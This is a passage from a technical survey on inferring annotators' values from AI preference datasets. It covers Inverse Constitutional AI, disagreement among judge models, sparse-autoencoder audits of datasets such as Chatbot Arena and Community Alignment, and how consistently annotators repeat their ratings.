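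Results from very small samples call for the same caution. Findeis and colleagues extracted a personal constitution for one Chatbot Arena user from 12 labels, and agreement with that user rose from 83% to 93%. This gain is about one more label out of 12, and it was measured on the same labels used to extract the constitution.

### One constitution, different decisions

When principles conflict, the same list can lead to different picks depending on how the principles are combined. Suppose answer *A* to a question about visas is short and correct, while *B* is long, neatly laid out and wrong on one point. "Select the more accurate answer" favours *A*, while "select the more detailed answer" and "select the better formatted answer" favour *B*. A majority vote of the principles picks *B*, but a procedure that gives priority to accuracy picks *A*. A language model with all three principles in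 its prompt could pick either.

*Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (Clifford, Amir and colleagues, including Findeis, 2026) therefore separates the process into three roles. A discoverer proposes principles. An annotator, here a language model rather than one of the people who made the labels, decides which answer each principle favours, if either. An executor then uses the principles to make the final choice. The team tested six models on each of three datasets (AlpacaEval, Chatbot Arena and PRISM), for 18 combinations, using constitutions of 30 principles.

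The table shows average reconstruction accuracy on held-out labels, both for the original method and for ICAI+, a refinement that the same team proposes.

| Executor | How it decides | ICAI | ICAI+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language-model judge | Reads the constitution and both answers | 64.5% | 65.5% |
| Majority vote | Counts the principles on each side | 60.7% | 64.6% |
| Priority vote | Follows the most accurate principle that applies | 60.1% | 62.5% |
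| Boosted trees | Combines many small decision trees | 61.3% | 64.6% |
| Single decision tree | Follows one branching series of questions | 58.0% | 62.3% |

With the original principles held fixed, the language-model judge and the majority vote picked the same answer on 73% of pairs. Two methods with these accuracies and unrelated errors would agree on about 53%, so the principles, or some bias that both methods share, constrain the outcome. On the other 27% of pairs, the winning answer depended on which method was used.

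Clifford and colleagues think the judge outscores the majority vote partly because it can compensate for vague wording and add criteria missing from the list. The result with cats and dogs makes this plausible. If so, some of the accuracy comes from the judge rather than the constitution. Their comparison does not include a judge without a constitution, which would help measure how much.

The single tree's low score is weak evidence against simple rules, because trees represent vote counts inefficiently. Clifford and colleagues prove that a tree needs at least 2^((*d*−1)/2) end points to reproduce a majority vote of *d* principles exactly, where *d* is odd. For 29 principles, that is 16,384 end points. A tree small enough to read can use only a few of the principles.

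Many of the original principles were also too narrow to be very useful. When the model DeepSeek v3.1 extracted principles from AlpacaEval, half of the 30 selected applied to no more than about two of the 520 training pairs. The average accuracy of the 30 fell from 88% on the training pairs to 59% on the test pairs. Henneking and Beger also extracted overly narrow principles in their own runs, including one to engage with the user's interest in Sahawiq, a hot sauce.

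### When models disagree about what a principle means

The annotator model is another source of variation. Clifford and colleagues gave the same principles to all six models. When two models agreed that a principle applied, they agreed on which answer it favoured 72% of the time for original ICAI principles and 73% for ICAI+ principles. (The paper's introduction gives 73% for the original principles, but its results table gives 72.2%.) When one model judged the same principles repeatedly, it agreed with itself on 81% of votes.

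Votes differ between two models about 28% of the time, and between repeated runs of the same model about 20% of the time. Most of this instability therefore occurs without changing the model, even though Clifford and colleagues set the temperature, which controls random variation in output, to zero. The remaining eight points or so reflect differences in how models interpret the text.

Some of those differences come from weak models. The smallest of the six, GPT-5.4-nano, agreed with the others on only 65% to 67% of votes. Without it, average agreement on the original principles rose to about 75%, and the closest pair, DeepSeek v3.1 and GPT-4o, reached 80%. All six models were older or smaller than the best available when the paper appeared, and stronger ones might agree more.

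Disagreement of this size also occurs outside work on extracted principles. *Autorubric* (2026), a framework for judging answers against written criteria, reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash gave the same verdict on 78.5% of criteria. Corrected for chance, that is 0.53 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The 72% from Clifford and colleagues corresponds to roughly 0.44, if votes for each answer are equally common. The tasks differ, but in both cases the wording left considerable room for interpretation.

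Some wording leaves less room for interpretation. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that models agreed relatively well on criteria with visible signs, such as whether an answer refuses a request, but did not share a definition of safety. This may affect which principles survive ICAI's testing step. If a model recognises numbered lists reliably but applies "shows respect" erratically, the rule about lists will predict labels better even if annotators cared more about respect.

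The principles also depend on which model extracts them. On PRISM, constitutions from DeepSeek v3.1 and GPT-4o-mini reached 65.7% and 66.0% accuracy, respectively. DeepSeek's principles dealt largely with feelings and relationships, for example "select the response that expresses understanding of the user's concern". GPT-4o-mini's included "select the response that includes practical cashflow management advice". A developer could therefore read two quite different accounts of the same annotators and be unable to choose between them on accuracy. Clifford and colleagues chose this pair because the scores were so close, so it does not show how often such a contrast occurs.

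### What refinement changes

ICAI+ tries to improve the principles before applying them. It tests each candidate on up to 100 labelled pairs and discards it early if it rarely applies or is right less than about 55% of the time. If accuracy is roughly 55% to 65%, the discoverer rewrites the principle using examples where it succeeded and failed. One rewritten principle favours concrete details about features, unless the prompt asks for a short or simplified answer.

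The refined principles apply to many more pairs, and agreement between the language-model judge and the majority vote rises from 73% to 78%. The majority vote becomes nearly as accurate as the judge, which helps with auditing because anyone can check how a vote came out. But the judge's accuracy rises by only one point on average, and that gain comes from AlpacaEval, the smallest of the three test sets, where accuracy rises from about 65% to 68%. It stays at about 60% on Chatbot Arena and falls slightly on PRISM.

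Clifford and colleagues describe the refined principles as less ambiguous. Agreement between executors supports this, but agreement between models over which answer a principle favours hardly changed. Greater agreement between models also does not imply a better account of people. In *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), an editing model rewrote the scoring-guide clauses that five language-model judges disagreed about most. The judges then agreed more with one another on a set of text summaries, but their agreement with human experts did not detectably change.

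Changing how the principles are generated has had similarly uneven results. Henneking and Beger asked for more general principles and kept the most typical one in each cluster instead of a random one. In another version, they grouped similar pairs before asking for principles. These changes raised accuracy from 71% to as much as 76% on pairs with a large difference in quality, but left it at about 61% on the ordinary harmlessness labels. Timothy Kostolansky also grouped pairs first in an earlier MIT thesis with the same title, *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024), and found that the groups followed conversation topics instead of the preferences expressed.

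### The missing third

Constitutions reproduce about 65% of labels. Some of the remaining labels must reflect noise or disagreement that no single list of principles could predict. For AlpacaEval, the 66% agreement between AlpacaFarm's annotators gives a rough ceiling on the share of labels a constitution could reproduce.

If two independent annotators agree on about 66% of pairs, the best possible predictor of one annotator's label could be right anywhere from 66% to 78% of the time, depending on how the disagreement is spread across pairs. The ceiling is 66% if everyone agrees on 32% of pairs and the other 68% are coin tosses, since both the annotators and the predictor then match a given label 32% + 34% = 66% of the time. The ceiling is 78% if every pair splits people 78 to 22. Two annotators still agree about 66% of the time (0.78² + 0.22²), but a predictor that always picks the more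 popular answer is right 78% of the time. A constitution that predicts 65% of labels correctly could therefore be anywhere from 1 to 13 points below the ceiling.

With the majority of four labels, as in AlpacaEval, the ceiling stays at 66% in the coin-toss case but rises to about 88% in the other. GPT-4o reaches 73% without a constitution, above the 66% ceiling, which suggests that the real labels are not at the coin-toss extreme. The same calculation is not possible for Chatbot Arena or PRISM, because each person judges answers to their own prompts and nobody else labels the same pair.

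Adding more principles does not seem to recover many of the remaining labels. Clifford and colleagues found that majority-vote accuracy under ICAI+ gained little beyond 20 to 30 principles. On Chatbot Arena it fell, because weaker principles began to outvote better ones. Separate constitutions might help if annotators want different things, and Findeis and colleagues found that constitutions for two regional groups in PRISM did not transfer between the groups.

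Annotators may also rely on conventions that appear in neither the answers nor the principles. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared models with human raters who scored texts against written scales. The models agreed most with the raters when a scale described something visible in the text, and less when a score seemed to depend on the raters' habits or on the population of texts they had in mind. For example, a rater who has marked hundreds of learners' essays may judge "good cohesion" relative to those essays. The paper cannot rule out other explanations, such as a general reluctance among models to give top scores.

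A reward model trained on the same labels could help separate noise from regularities that the constitution missed. If the reward model predicted 75% of held-out labels and the constitution predicted 65%, missed regularities would account for at least ten points of the constitution's error. Findeis and colleagues tried a small reward model, which predicted 69% of AlpacaEval's true labels, but it had so little training data that the result is inconclusive. Even a clear gap would not show whether the missed regularities were values or artifacts.

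### Reasons that sound respectable

Language models tend to give plausible-sounding reasons, which influenced how Findeis and colleagues designed ICAI. A single prompt rarely produced both flattering and unflattering rules, so they added a second prompt telling the model that the selection was meant to find bad answers and that its rules must reflect this. When they used only one neutral prompt, accuracy on the reversed planted rules fell from 84% to 63%, though results varied widely between runs. Clifford and colleagues instead ask the model for the features that "make one text superior to another", which favors flattering rules even though the annotators may have chosen texts for reasons unrelated to superiority.

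The prompts can also determine whether a tendency looks like a value or an artifact. The best constitution for the true AlpacaEval labels contains both "select the response that includes redundant information" and "select the response that provides detailed information and context", which would both tend to favour longer answers. Readers who see only the rule about detail may conclude that annotators wanted thorough answers, while those who see only the rule about redundancy may conclude that padding fooled them. If the two rules pick the same answers, the testing step cannot distinguish between them.

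Extraction produced reasonable-sounding principles even when the labels were reversed to favour the answers that annotators had rejected. The best constitution for the reversed labels included "select the response that maintains consistency in classification", while the best constitution for the true labels had a rule in favour of "consistent category naming". These rules imply opposite preferences, so they can hardly both be right as general descriptions of the annotators. Each may have fitted its own sample, because the two constitutions came from different random samples of 65 pairs and a rule needs to apply to only seven of those pairs to pass the filter.

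Asking for more reasons per label is one possible remedy. *Democratic ICAI* (Kingslin, Natekar and colleagues, 2026) has several personas debate why an annotator might have chosen an answer, then draws principles from the competing arguments. On two benchmarks of creative work, this improved average prediction over ICAI-style methods. Debate may well bring up motives that a single explanation would miss, such as a taste for dark humour. Kingslin and colleagues also report that language models preferred the resulting constitutions, but this is poor evidence that they are accurate, since a model that tends to propose respectable reasons is likely to favour them too.

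## Audits of published preference datasets

Inverse Constitutional AI asks a language model to explain a preference label, so the explanation can sound respectable without being the real reason for the label. Researchers can also examine the answers before looking at the labels.

In earlier audits, researchers chose which differences to look for. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Goyal and colleagues, 2024) studied length. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found a bias towards sycophantic answers, which side with the user's beliefs at the expense of the truth. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2024) found that annotators sometimes favoured an assertive answer over a truthful one. *Value Imprint* (Obi, Pant and colleagues, 2024) audited RLHF datasets for several human values at once. Because of this work,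 researchers now commonly suspect biases towards length and flattery, but testing for these doesn't reveal preferences that hardly anyone would have thought to test for, such as a dislike of advice about renting an eco-friendly outfit.

### Listing the differences first

Movva and colleagues wanted to find such patterns without guessing them. One pair from Community Alignment shows how their method works. A beginner asks for help building a website. One answer begins with the site's purpose and audience, while the other begins with its environmental impact and recommends a hosting company that runs on renewable energy. The annotator preferred the first.

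The researchers subtract one answer's embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers, from the other's. The result represents how the answers differ, but people can't interpret it. The researchers then train a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, to reconstruct these differences across the whole dataset from only 32 features, with about four active in an average pair. This limit pushes each feature towards representing a single recurring contrast. For the website pair, one active feature would be whether an answer mentions the environment, and its sign would show which answer did.

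Next, GPT-5 reads five pairs in which a feature is strongly active and describes the contrast in a few words. GPT-5-mini applies that description to 300 other pairs, and the researchers keep the feature only if these verdicts correlate with its actual values. The surviving features are the dataset's measurable preferences. The labels come in only at the last step, a separate regression for each feature:

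$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(\alpha + \beta z + \gamma \ell), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

Here *z* is the feature's value for the pair, ℓ is the difference in word count and α is a constant. The coefficient β measures how strongly the feature is associated with being chosen when the two answers are equally long, and γ measures the same association for length. A feature with a reliable β counts as an expressed preference.

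Movva and colleagues convert β into a change in win rate, which is *A*'s chance of winning when *A* has more of the feature minus its chance when *B* has more. Because they shuffled the order of the answers, a change of −34 points means that the answer with more of the feature wins about 33% of the time and the other answer about 67%.

The researchers used all the features together to predict held-out picks, to see how much of the labels they explain. They report the AUC, the probability that a predictor rates *A* higher in a random pair that *A* won than in a random pair that *A* lost. Guessing gives 0.5. Across five datasets, the features averaged 0.672 and a reward model trained on the same labels averaged 0.766. The features achieved 93% of the reward model's improvement over guessing on Chatbot Arena, but only 30% on HH-RLHF. A short, readable list of features therefore captures nearly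 all of what a reward model can learn from Arena votes, but far less of what it can learn from HH-RLHF, where much of the signal may depend on how an answer fits its prompt.

The written descriptions are also less precise than the numerical features they describe. Across all features, the average correlation between the two was 0.33, and about 20 of every 32 features passed the test. Even features that passed can have similar descriptions but opposite effects. In PRISM, "neutral, impersonal tone; avoids first-person opinions" gains 5 points, while "avoids personal opinions; uses a neutral, informational tone" loses 8. The two features must pick out different kinds of answer, but an auditor who saw only one of these descriptions would write a principle that the other contradicts.

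Even so, Movva and colleagues' method finds predictive features that Inverse Constitutional AI misses. They took the top ten features from each method on each of five datasets. After controlling for length, 43 of their method's 50 features predicted the labels, compared with 28 of 50 for Inverse Constitutional AI. Its principles tended to be general, such as giving specific answers, and none captured the largest effect on Chatbot Arena.

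### Preferences that change sign

The audit covers five of the datasets already described (Chatbot Arena, Community Alignment, HH-RLHF, PRISM and PKU-SafeRLHF), as well as Tulu 3, a mixture of preference data for training open models, and a set of Reddit comments. People wrote the Reddit comments, and upvotes take the place of hired annotators' labels. One comment counts as preferred to another if it has at least ten upvotes and twice as many as the other. Movva and colleagues removed questions with an objectively correct answer, such as mathematics and coding, because embeddings capture little information about whether an answer is correct. The table shows some of the larger effects.

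| Dataset | What the answer does | Change in win rate (points) | Share of pairs with the feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Uses Markdown formatting: headings, lists, bold type | +19 | 45% |
| Chatbot Arena | Refuses the request | −31 | 16% |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 | 23% |
| HH-RLHF | Engages with a violent or illegal request | −14 | 9% |
| PRISM | Informs in several sentences instead of refusing or barely replying | +44 | 23% |
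| PRISM | Declines to give opinions on controversial topics | −14 | 20% |
| Community Alignment | Gives concrete, practical suggestions | +36 | 24% |
| Community Alignment | Uses prose, not lists | −48 | 16% |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 | 13% |
| Reddit | Uses informal language or slang | +7 | 10% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Fulfils a harmful request | −34 | 27% |
| Tulu 3 | Gives a short, minimal reply | −34 | 42% |

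Two preferences recur across the datasets, for direct answers and for structured formatting. Most other preferences appear in only one dataset. Movva and colleagues used GPT-5-mini to check 10,000 pairs from each of five datasets for the same dozen features, and some effects changed sign between datasets. A flippant joke in place of advice made an answer more likely to be preferred on Reddit and Chatbot Arena but less likely in HH-RLHF. Arena users preferred an informal, expressive tone, but in PRISM the dislike of it was the largest effect of all. Reddit users favoured critical answers that stressed bad consequences, while Community Alignment's annotators did not.

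Reddit users prefer jokes only slightly. The joke feature that the autoencoder found in the Reddit data gains only 3 points, so the joke wins about 51 or 52 times in 100. A curt, dismissive quip loses 3 points. Still, "select the answer without jokes" would be a sound principle for HH-RLHF and a slightly bad one for Reddit.

Reddit users and Anthropic's crowdworkers may value humour differently, but their labels could also differ because almost everything else about the two datasets does. On Reddit, a person chose to post the joke below a question that strangers read partly for entertainment. In HH-RLHF, an early chatbot wrote the joke, and the reader is a worker instructed to pick the more helpful answer. The same person could upvote the first joke and reject the second without changing her mind about humour. Each dataset is evidence of a preference in a particular setting, so a principle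 that leaves out the setting is broader than the labels support. When developers train on a mixture of datasets, whether jokes are favoured will depend on the proportions of the mixture.

Anthropic's red-teaming annotators for HH-RLHF picked the more harmful answer, but in the released files, as Findeis and colleagues describe them, the less harmful answer is marked as chosen, so somebody must have reversed those labels before release. The 14-point penalty for engaging with violent requests therefore rests partly on the annotators' judgment of which answer was worse and partly on Anthropic's decision that the worse answer should be marked as rejected.

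### Refusals on Chatbot Arena

Of the five features with the largest effects on Arena, three concern potentially unsafe content. The largest is the 31-point penalty for refusing. In the pairs where this feature is strongest, one model has correctly refused a toxic request, and visitors overwhelmingly vote for the other model, which complied. Avoiding sexual descriptions carries a further 14-point penalty. To check whether this penalty only reflected the dislike of refusals, Movva and colleagues removed every pair with an explicit refusal, and the effect did not change.

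Arena users vote on answers to their own requests, so these votes are poor evidence that people in general prefer unsafe answers. Someone who asks for an erotic story and gets an apology has not received what she asked for, and her vote reflects that. Visitors who would never make such a request, and might be glad that the model refused it, don't vote on that pair. In PKU-SafeRLHF, where people judge harmful requests as a task, they tend to prefer the safe answer. The two datasets can therefore disagree about refusals even if the public holds a single view.

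To repair the data, Movva and colleagues then took up to 1,000 pairs in which the refusal feature was strongest, swapped the chosen and rejected answers, and trained a small reward model on the result. A model trained without the swaps scored 8.9% on the safety part of RewardBench 2, a test of reward models on which guessing would score 25%, so it had learned to favour unsafe answers. With 1,000 labels swapped, the model scored 46.2%, while its scores on everything else, including mathematics and following instructions, stayed within the margin of error. The same swaps moved 16 of the 30 models on the leaderboard by at least 50 points on Arena's rating scale, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112.

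Because the researchers changed only the labels, this is good evidence that the original labels caused the reward model to score unsafe answers highly. It is not evidence about the visitors. Nobody asked them whether they regretted their votes, and because RewardBench 2 measures agreement with its makers' view of what is safe, the score would have risen just as much if every one of those votes had been sincere and considered. In Coyne's terms, the researchers treated the labels as an extension of a designer's judgment and corrected the ones that departed from it. A developer may have excellent reasons to do that, but a constitution extracted from the corrected data would describe the developer's policy on refusals rather than what Arena's visitors wanted.

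### The sustainability penalty

Community Alignment's annotators picked the best of four answers by personal opinion alone, which should make their labels unusually good evidence of their values. Answers that emphasised sustainability lost 34 points. A method that turns predictive features into rules would produce something like "select the answer that does not emphasise sustainability". Although 75% of the annotators identify as centre or left-leaning, a reader would conclude from this rule that they cared little about the environment or were hostile to it. Movva and colleagues examined the pairs for another explanation.

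The website question is typical. In another pair, a user wants stylish and elegant outfits for a formal event. The preferred answer suggests a black tuxedo with a white shirt, while the rejected one says sustainability should come first even for formal events and recommends renting or thrift shopping. In a third, a user asks what is driving the growth of remote work, and the annotator chose the answer about work-life balance over the one about carbon emissions from commuting. Movva and colleagues conclude that sustainability was not relevant to what these users had asked.

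A hypothetical example shows how badly the naive rule could mislead. Suppose that in each of 100 pairs, one answer stresses sustainability. Ninety of the prompts have nothing to do with the environment, and the sustainability answer wins 28% of those. It wins 80% of the ten that are about the environment. Overall, it wins about 33 of the 100 pairs, the rate that the 34-point penalty implies. The naive rule matches the other 67 labels, slightly better than the roughly 65% that whole constitutions typically achieve, but it is wrong on eight of the ten prompts where the annotators' views about the environment mattered.

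The rest of the Community Alignment results mostly support the explanation. Answers also gained when they did *not* emphasise community ties (20 points), technological solutions (19) or economics (14), and they lost 25 points for offering cultural or spiritual reflections in place of practical details and 10 for luxury. A simpler account than hostility to the environment is that people who ask a practical question dislike answers that bring in a theme they didn't ask about. If the sustainability penalty showed hostility to the environment, the other results would, by the same reasoning, show hostility to community, technology, economics and spirituality. The principle "Select the answer that sticks to what the user asked" would cover nearly all of these results.

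However, annotators' values may account for part of the sustainability penalty. Answers that promoted traditional, cautious choices and respect for authority gained 17 points, which fits an explanation based on conservative values at least as well. The 75% figure includes people in the political centre, and the size of the penalty varies with annotators' politics and country. Separating the two explanations would require testing whether the penalty disappears on prompts where the environment is clearly relevant.

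The method could hardly have produced the better principle, because irrelevance is a relation between an answer and a question. The autoencoder uses the two answers without the prompt, and the instructions to GPT-5 asked for an attribute that could be present in an individual response. A person noticed the irrelevance by reading the examples. Movva and colleagues recommend this kind of reading, with the descriptions as a starting point, and they warn that a reward model trained on these labels may apply the penalty even to prompts about sustainability.

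### How the answers limit what annotators can express

Those intrusive answers arose because Community Alignment deliberately prompted one model to write four answers with diverse values. PRISM drew its answers from 21 different models, with settings that encourage random variation. Participants in both projects received the same instruction to start a conversation about something that involved their values.

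The measurable preferences differ considerably between PRISM and Community Alignment. In PRISM, answers vary mainly in style, tone and willingness to engage; for example, one model discusses abortion and another declines. In Community Alignment, the style is fairly constant and the content varies, for example between criticism and optimism or between budget and luxury. None of the 23 features that Movva and colleagues describe for PRISM concerns the environment, and none of the 31 for Community Alignment concerns refusing to answer.

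If the same thousand people had labelled both PRISM and Community Alignment, an auditor would learn from PRISM that they want a model to engage with hard subjects in a balanced tone, and from Community Alignment that they want lists and practical advice. Both constitutions could be accurate, but a reader might think they described two different populations.

When developers sample answers from ordinary models, the answers may never differ on the values that people hold. Prompting a model for diverse values makes the answers differ, but some will force a value into a question that did not call for it, and the labels then partly measure how clumsily the value was added. Movva and colleagues point out that developers can check which preferences the answers can measure before paying for any labels. Such a check could have shown that many of the green answers did not fit their prompts.

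A missing feature is only weak evidence that the answers do not differ in that respect. An autoencoder with 32 features yielded 24 distinct contrasts in Community Alignment, and one with 128 yielded 72. The researchers kept the shorter list because the additional contrasts did not improve predictions, but a rare contrast could matter a great deal to a few annotators while hardly affecting an average.

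### Length, formatting and confidence

Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Forensics*, took a more traditional approach. They compiled 40 traits, such as "is more verbose", and had Gemini 2.5 Flash decide which answer in each pair showed more of each. They then compared its verdicts with the annotators' picks. Their measure, called strength, multiplies the share of pairs to which a trait applies by the agreement beyond chance on those pairs. Since chance agreement here is 50%, this reduces to

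$$\text{strength} = \frac{\text{matches} - \text{misses}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

so a strength of 0.17 means 17 more matches than misses for every 100 pairs. In 10,000 Arena conversations from the summer of 2024, the most rewarded traits were structured formatting (0.17), verbosity (0.16), factual correctness (0.11), giving examples (0.10) and confidence (0.10). Conciseness scored −0.09 and refusing to answer −0.05.

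The last figure is consistent with the 31-point penalty because the refusal feature appears in only 16% of Movva and colleagues' Arena pairs, and 16% of −0.31 is −0.05. A constitution ranked by overall strength would place refusals far below formatting, although a refusal does much more harm to an answer when it occurs. The same calculation for Markdown gives 0.09, about half the strength of structured formatting in *Feedback Forensics*. The two audits define formatting differently, but part of the gap probably comes from length, which only Movva and colleagues hold constant. Formatted answers tend to be long, so without that control, the strength attributed to formatting includes some of the effect of length.

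Factual correctness is the trait on the list that most resembles a value, and it could not have appeared in the other audit, which excluded questions with right answers. But its score depends on which answer Gemini labels correct. If Gemini tends to label more detailed answers correct, some of the 0.11 reflects verbosity too.

In the original paper on Inverse Constitutional AI, Findeis and colleagues also searched for biases. They generated 400 candidate principles from 1,000 pairs, picked out by hand those that sounded problematic, and tested them on about 13,000 pairs. The table shows how often each principle matched the label on pairs where GPT-4o-mini judged it relevant, with the share of relevant pairs in brackets.

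| "Select the response that ..." | AlpacaEval | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| is overly lengthy and lacks brevity | 52% (80%) | 57% (97%) | 58% (97%) |
| contains redundant information | too few pairs | 40% (13%) | 35% (3%) |
| provides a numbered list format | 73% (12%) | 62% (46%) | 72% (18%) |
| presents a definitive stance without nuance | 59% (11%) | 57% (11%) | 49% (31%) |
| emphasizes neutrality over providing information | too few pairs | 41% (10%) | 58% (46%) |

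Longer answers won somewhat more often even in PRISM, whose designers had asked the models for short ones. But the word "overly" adds a criticism that the labels do not contain. GPT-4o-mini marked the rule as relevant to 97% of pairs. That many pairs cannot include an overly long answer, so it evidently applied the rule as "longer". In the second row, when the model identified redundant information, the answer containing it usually lost. Annotators may therefore have preferred longer answers because these often contained more, and rejected padding when they noticed it. The length effect would then fall between a value and an artifact, because annotators wanted content and length was an imperfect sign of it.

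The preference for a definitive stance also depends on the answers available. Findeis and colleagues suggest that annotators may have been reacting against models that hedge too much. If every answer is overcautious, people who want moderate caution will keep choosing the more confident one. We can infer from their labels that they wanted less hedging, but not how much less.

*Feedback Forensics* also compares types of annotator, using 10,000 pairs of answers from MultiPref that were each judged by two experts, two non-experts and GPT-4 Turbo. All of them favoured longer answers, with a strength of 0.30 to 0.32 for the experts, 0.37 for the non-experts and 0.38 for GPT-4 Turbo. Findeis and colleagues think that non-experts and language models may rely more on simple heuristics. If they are right, a principle about length partly reflects the annotators' expertise and effort. The differences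 are modest, though, so hiring experts would shrink the length effect without removing it.

Developers can also tune their models to what voters reward, which changes the answers that later voters see. In the spring of 2025, an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick competed on Chatbot Arena while Meta released a different version to the public. On the same prompts, the Arena version was more verbose than the public one (a strength of 0.97, where the maximum is 1) and more enthusiastic (0.95). Once many competitors write like this, their answers differ less in verbosity, and a later audit could find a weaker preference for it even if voters' tastes had not changed.

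### What a correlation can support

Both teams warn that these are correlations, and that remains true after controlling for length, because answers of equal length can differ in many other ways. Movva and colleagues also test each feature separately, so when two features tend to occur together, the same votes can count toward both results. The 36-point gain for practical suggestions and the 34-point loss for sustainability may come from many of the same votes, because an answer that opens with the environmental impact of websites also takes longer to reach the instructions for building one.

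Controlling for length can remove part of a genuine value along with the artifact, because annotators who value thoroughness will choose longer answers. Without the control, many of the resulting features just measure length. An auditor would therefore do well to look at both versions. On PRISM, for instance, the numbered-list rule matches 72% of the relevant labels with no control for length, yet the nearest feature in Movva and colleagues' audit, a single high-level response *without* lists, gains 5 points.

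For a developer who wants to know what a model will learn, correlation may be enough. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) planted traits such as cheerfulness and overconfidence in training data. After adding a trait to 5% of the examples in an earlier stage of training, they wrote new pairs for 5% of the prompts in a preference dataset called Dolci. In each pair, the chosen answer had the trait and the rejected answer was neutral. The trained model displayed all the traits. It became more cheerful, for example, even though no annotator had preferred cheerfulness.

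Finding out what annotators value takes more than a correlation, and the first thing to check is whether an annotator made the label at all. In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) compared five open datasets, including UltraFeedback, whose preferences come from GPT-4. A constitution extracted from UltraFeedback would therefore describe a language model's preferences. The researchers also had a separate reward model score every pair, and in four of the five datasets it agreed with the recorded choice only 70% to 80% of the time. They suspect that many of the remaining choices were arbitrary or fell between nearly identical answers. Some may instead be deliberate choices that the reward model, trained on other people's preferences, fails to predict. With one recorded choice per pair, an auditor cannot distinguish a mistake from an unusual preference. Showing annotators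 the same pair again would help, because they should repeat an unusual preference more reliably than a mistake.

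## Repeated ratings: whether annotators give the same answer twice

In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse compared survey answers that the same people had given to the same questions at different times, and on several political issues the answers were only weakly correlated. As Ghafouri and colleagues recount, later work suggested that people without an opinion answer anyway, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. These answers are the non-attitudes that the *Position* paper raises as a concern. Adding an "I don't know" option to a survey greatly changes the distribution of answers.

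The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in 1995 that people often have relevant considerations in mind but haven't ranked their options, so they construct a preference when asked. In earlier experiments, people who chose one option over another gave the rejected option a higher number when asked to rate both. Describing the same outcome as a "90% survival rate" or a "10% mortality rate" also led to different choices. If Slovic is right, a second answer can differ from the first because a different consideration came to mind, even if neither answer was a mistake.

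Non-attitudes make annotators' values harder to detect, but in a large dataset they seldom add false values to a constitution. Suppose a principle matches 80% of the labels that express a real preference. If 30% of all labels are non-attitudes, answered as if by coin toss, the principle matches only 71% overall (0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 50%). Constructed preferences can add false values, because they may depend on what the annotator was shown. If something on the page makes everyone think about politeness, the constitution will contain a rule about politeness that annotators might not have followed on a different page.

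### Four types of answer and how to tell them apart

Ghafouri and colleagues sort annotators' answers into four types and propose a test for each.

| Type | What happened | What should reveal it | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The annotator had no preference and answered because the task required it | She answers differently when she sees the same item again | Exclude the answer or give it less weight |
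| Constructed preference | She assembled a judgment from whatever stood out | Her answer changes when the wording changes but the meaning does not | Improve the question and interpret the answer cautiously |
| Measurement artifact | She misread the answer, misused the scale or was not paying attention | Her answer depends on the order of presentation, or she praises an obvious failure | Fix the form or screen annotators |
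| Genuine preference | She has a real attitude, though it may be unsettled | Her answers survive the other tests and fit her answers on related items | Use it for training |

For repeated items, they measure an annotator's consistency as

$$\mathrm{Temp}_a = \frac{1}{|X_{\mathrm{rep}}|}\sum_{x \in X_{\mathrm{rep}}} \mathbf{1}\big[r_a(x,c_1) = r_a(x,c_2)\big]$$

Here *X*_rep is the set of items that annotator *a* saw twice, and *r*ₐ(*x*, *c*₁) and *r*ₐ(*x*, *c*₂) are her two answers to item *x*. The bracket is 1 if the answers match and 0 otherwise. With two options, an annotator who answered by tossing a coin would score about 0.5.

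A result between 0.5 and 1 is harder to interpret. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that someone who picks *A* on 75% of occasions may have a weak preference for *A*, which a developer can reasonably train on. But she could also have no preference on half the items and a firm one on the rest, and a developer could not distinguish the two cases from her overall consistency alone. These tests also don't detect an annotator who interprets "helpful" in her own way and applies that interpretation every time.

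### The repeated items in PRISM

PRISM and PluriHarms contain no deliberately repeated items, so Ghafouri and colleagues searched both datasets for pairs of similar prompts that the same person had rated. They called a pair inconsistent if the two scores differed by at least 15 points on a scale of about 100. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs were inconsistent, and in PluriHarms, 240 of 673 were.

In PRISM, they narrowed the 136 cases to the 44 in which the prompt, answer and model were all identical. The two scores in these cases differed by 35 points on average. They then classified each case based on its content, the quality of the answer, the pattern of scores, whether reasonable criteria conflicted, and whether anyone could plausibly hold a stable preference about it. They classified 25 cases (57%) as non-attitudes, 14 (32%) as constructed preferences, four as measurement artifacts and one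 as a genuine but unsettled preference.

The most striking example of a non-attitude came from a participant who wrote "Hello" and gave the reply, "Hi there! How can I help you today?", scores of 10, 50 and 100. In an example of a constructed preference, a participant asked whether Kanye West was a good role model and scored the same neutral answer 87 and 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced at one moment and evasive at another. In an example of a measurement artifact, a participant gave scores of 47 and 1 to an answer that merely repeated the prompt.

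Ghafouri and colleagues looked only at items with conflicting scores, so the 57% is a share of conflicts rather than of all labels and, as they acknowledge, gives no base rate. When they released PRISM, Kirk and colleagues had examined every case they could find of one participant scoring an identical answer to an identical prompt more than once, whether or not the scores conflicted. By coincidence, there were also 44 of these. The median difference was 1 point and the mean 5.8, and about three-quarters of the differences were 6 points or less. Most of these duplicates arose when two related models gave the same reply on one screen, so they measure how precisely people use the slider and provide little evidence of whether people would give the same score a week later.

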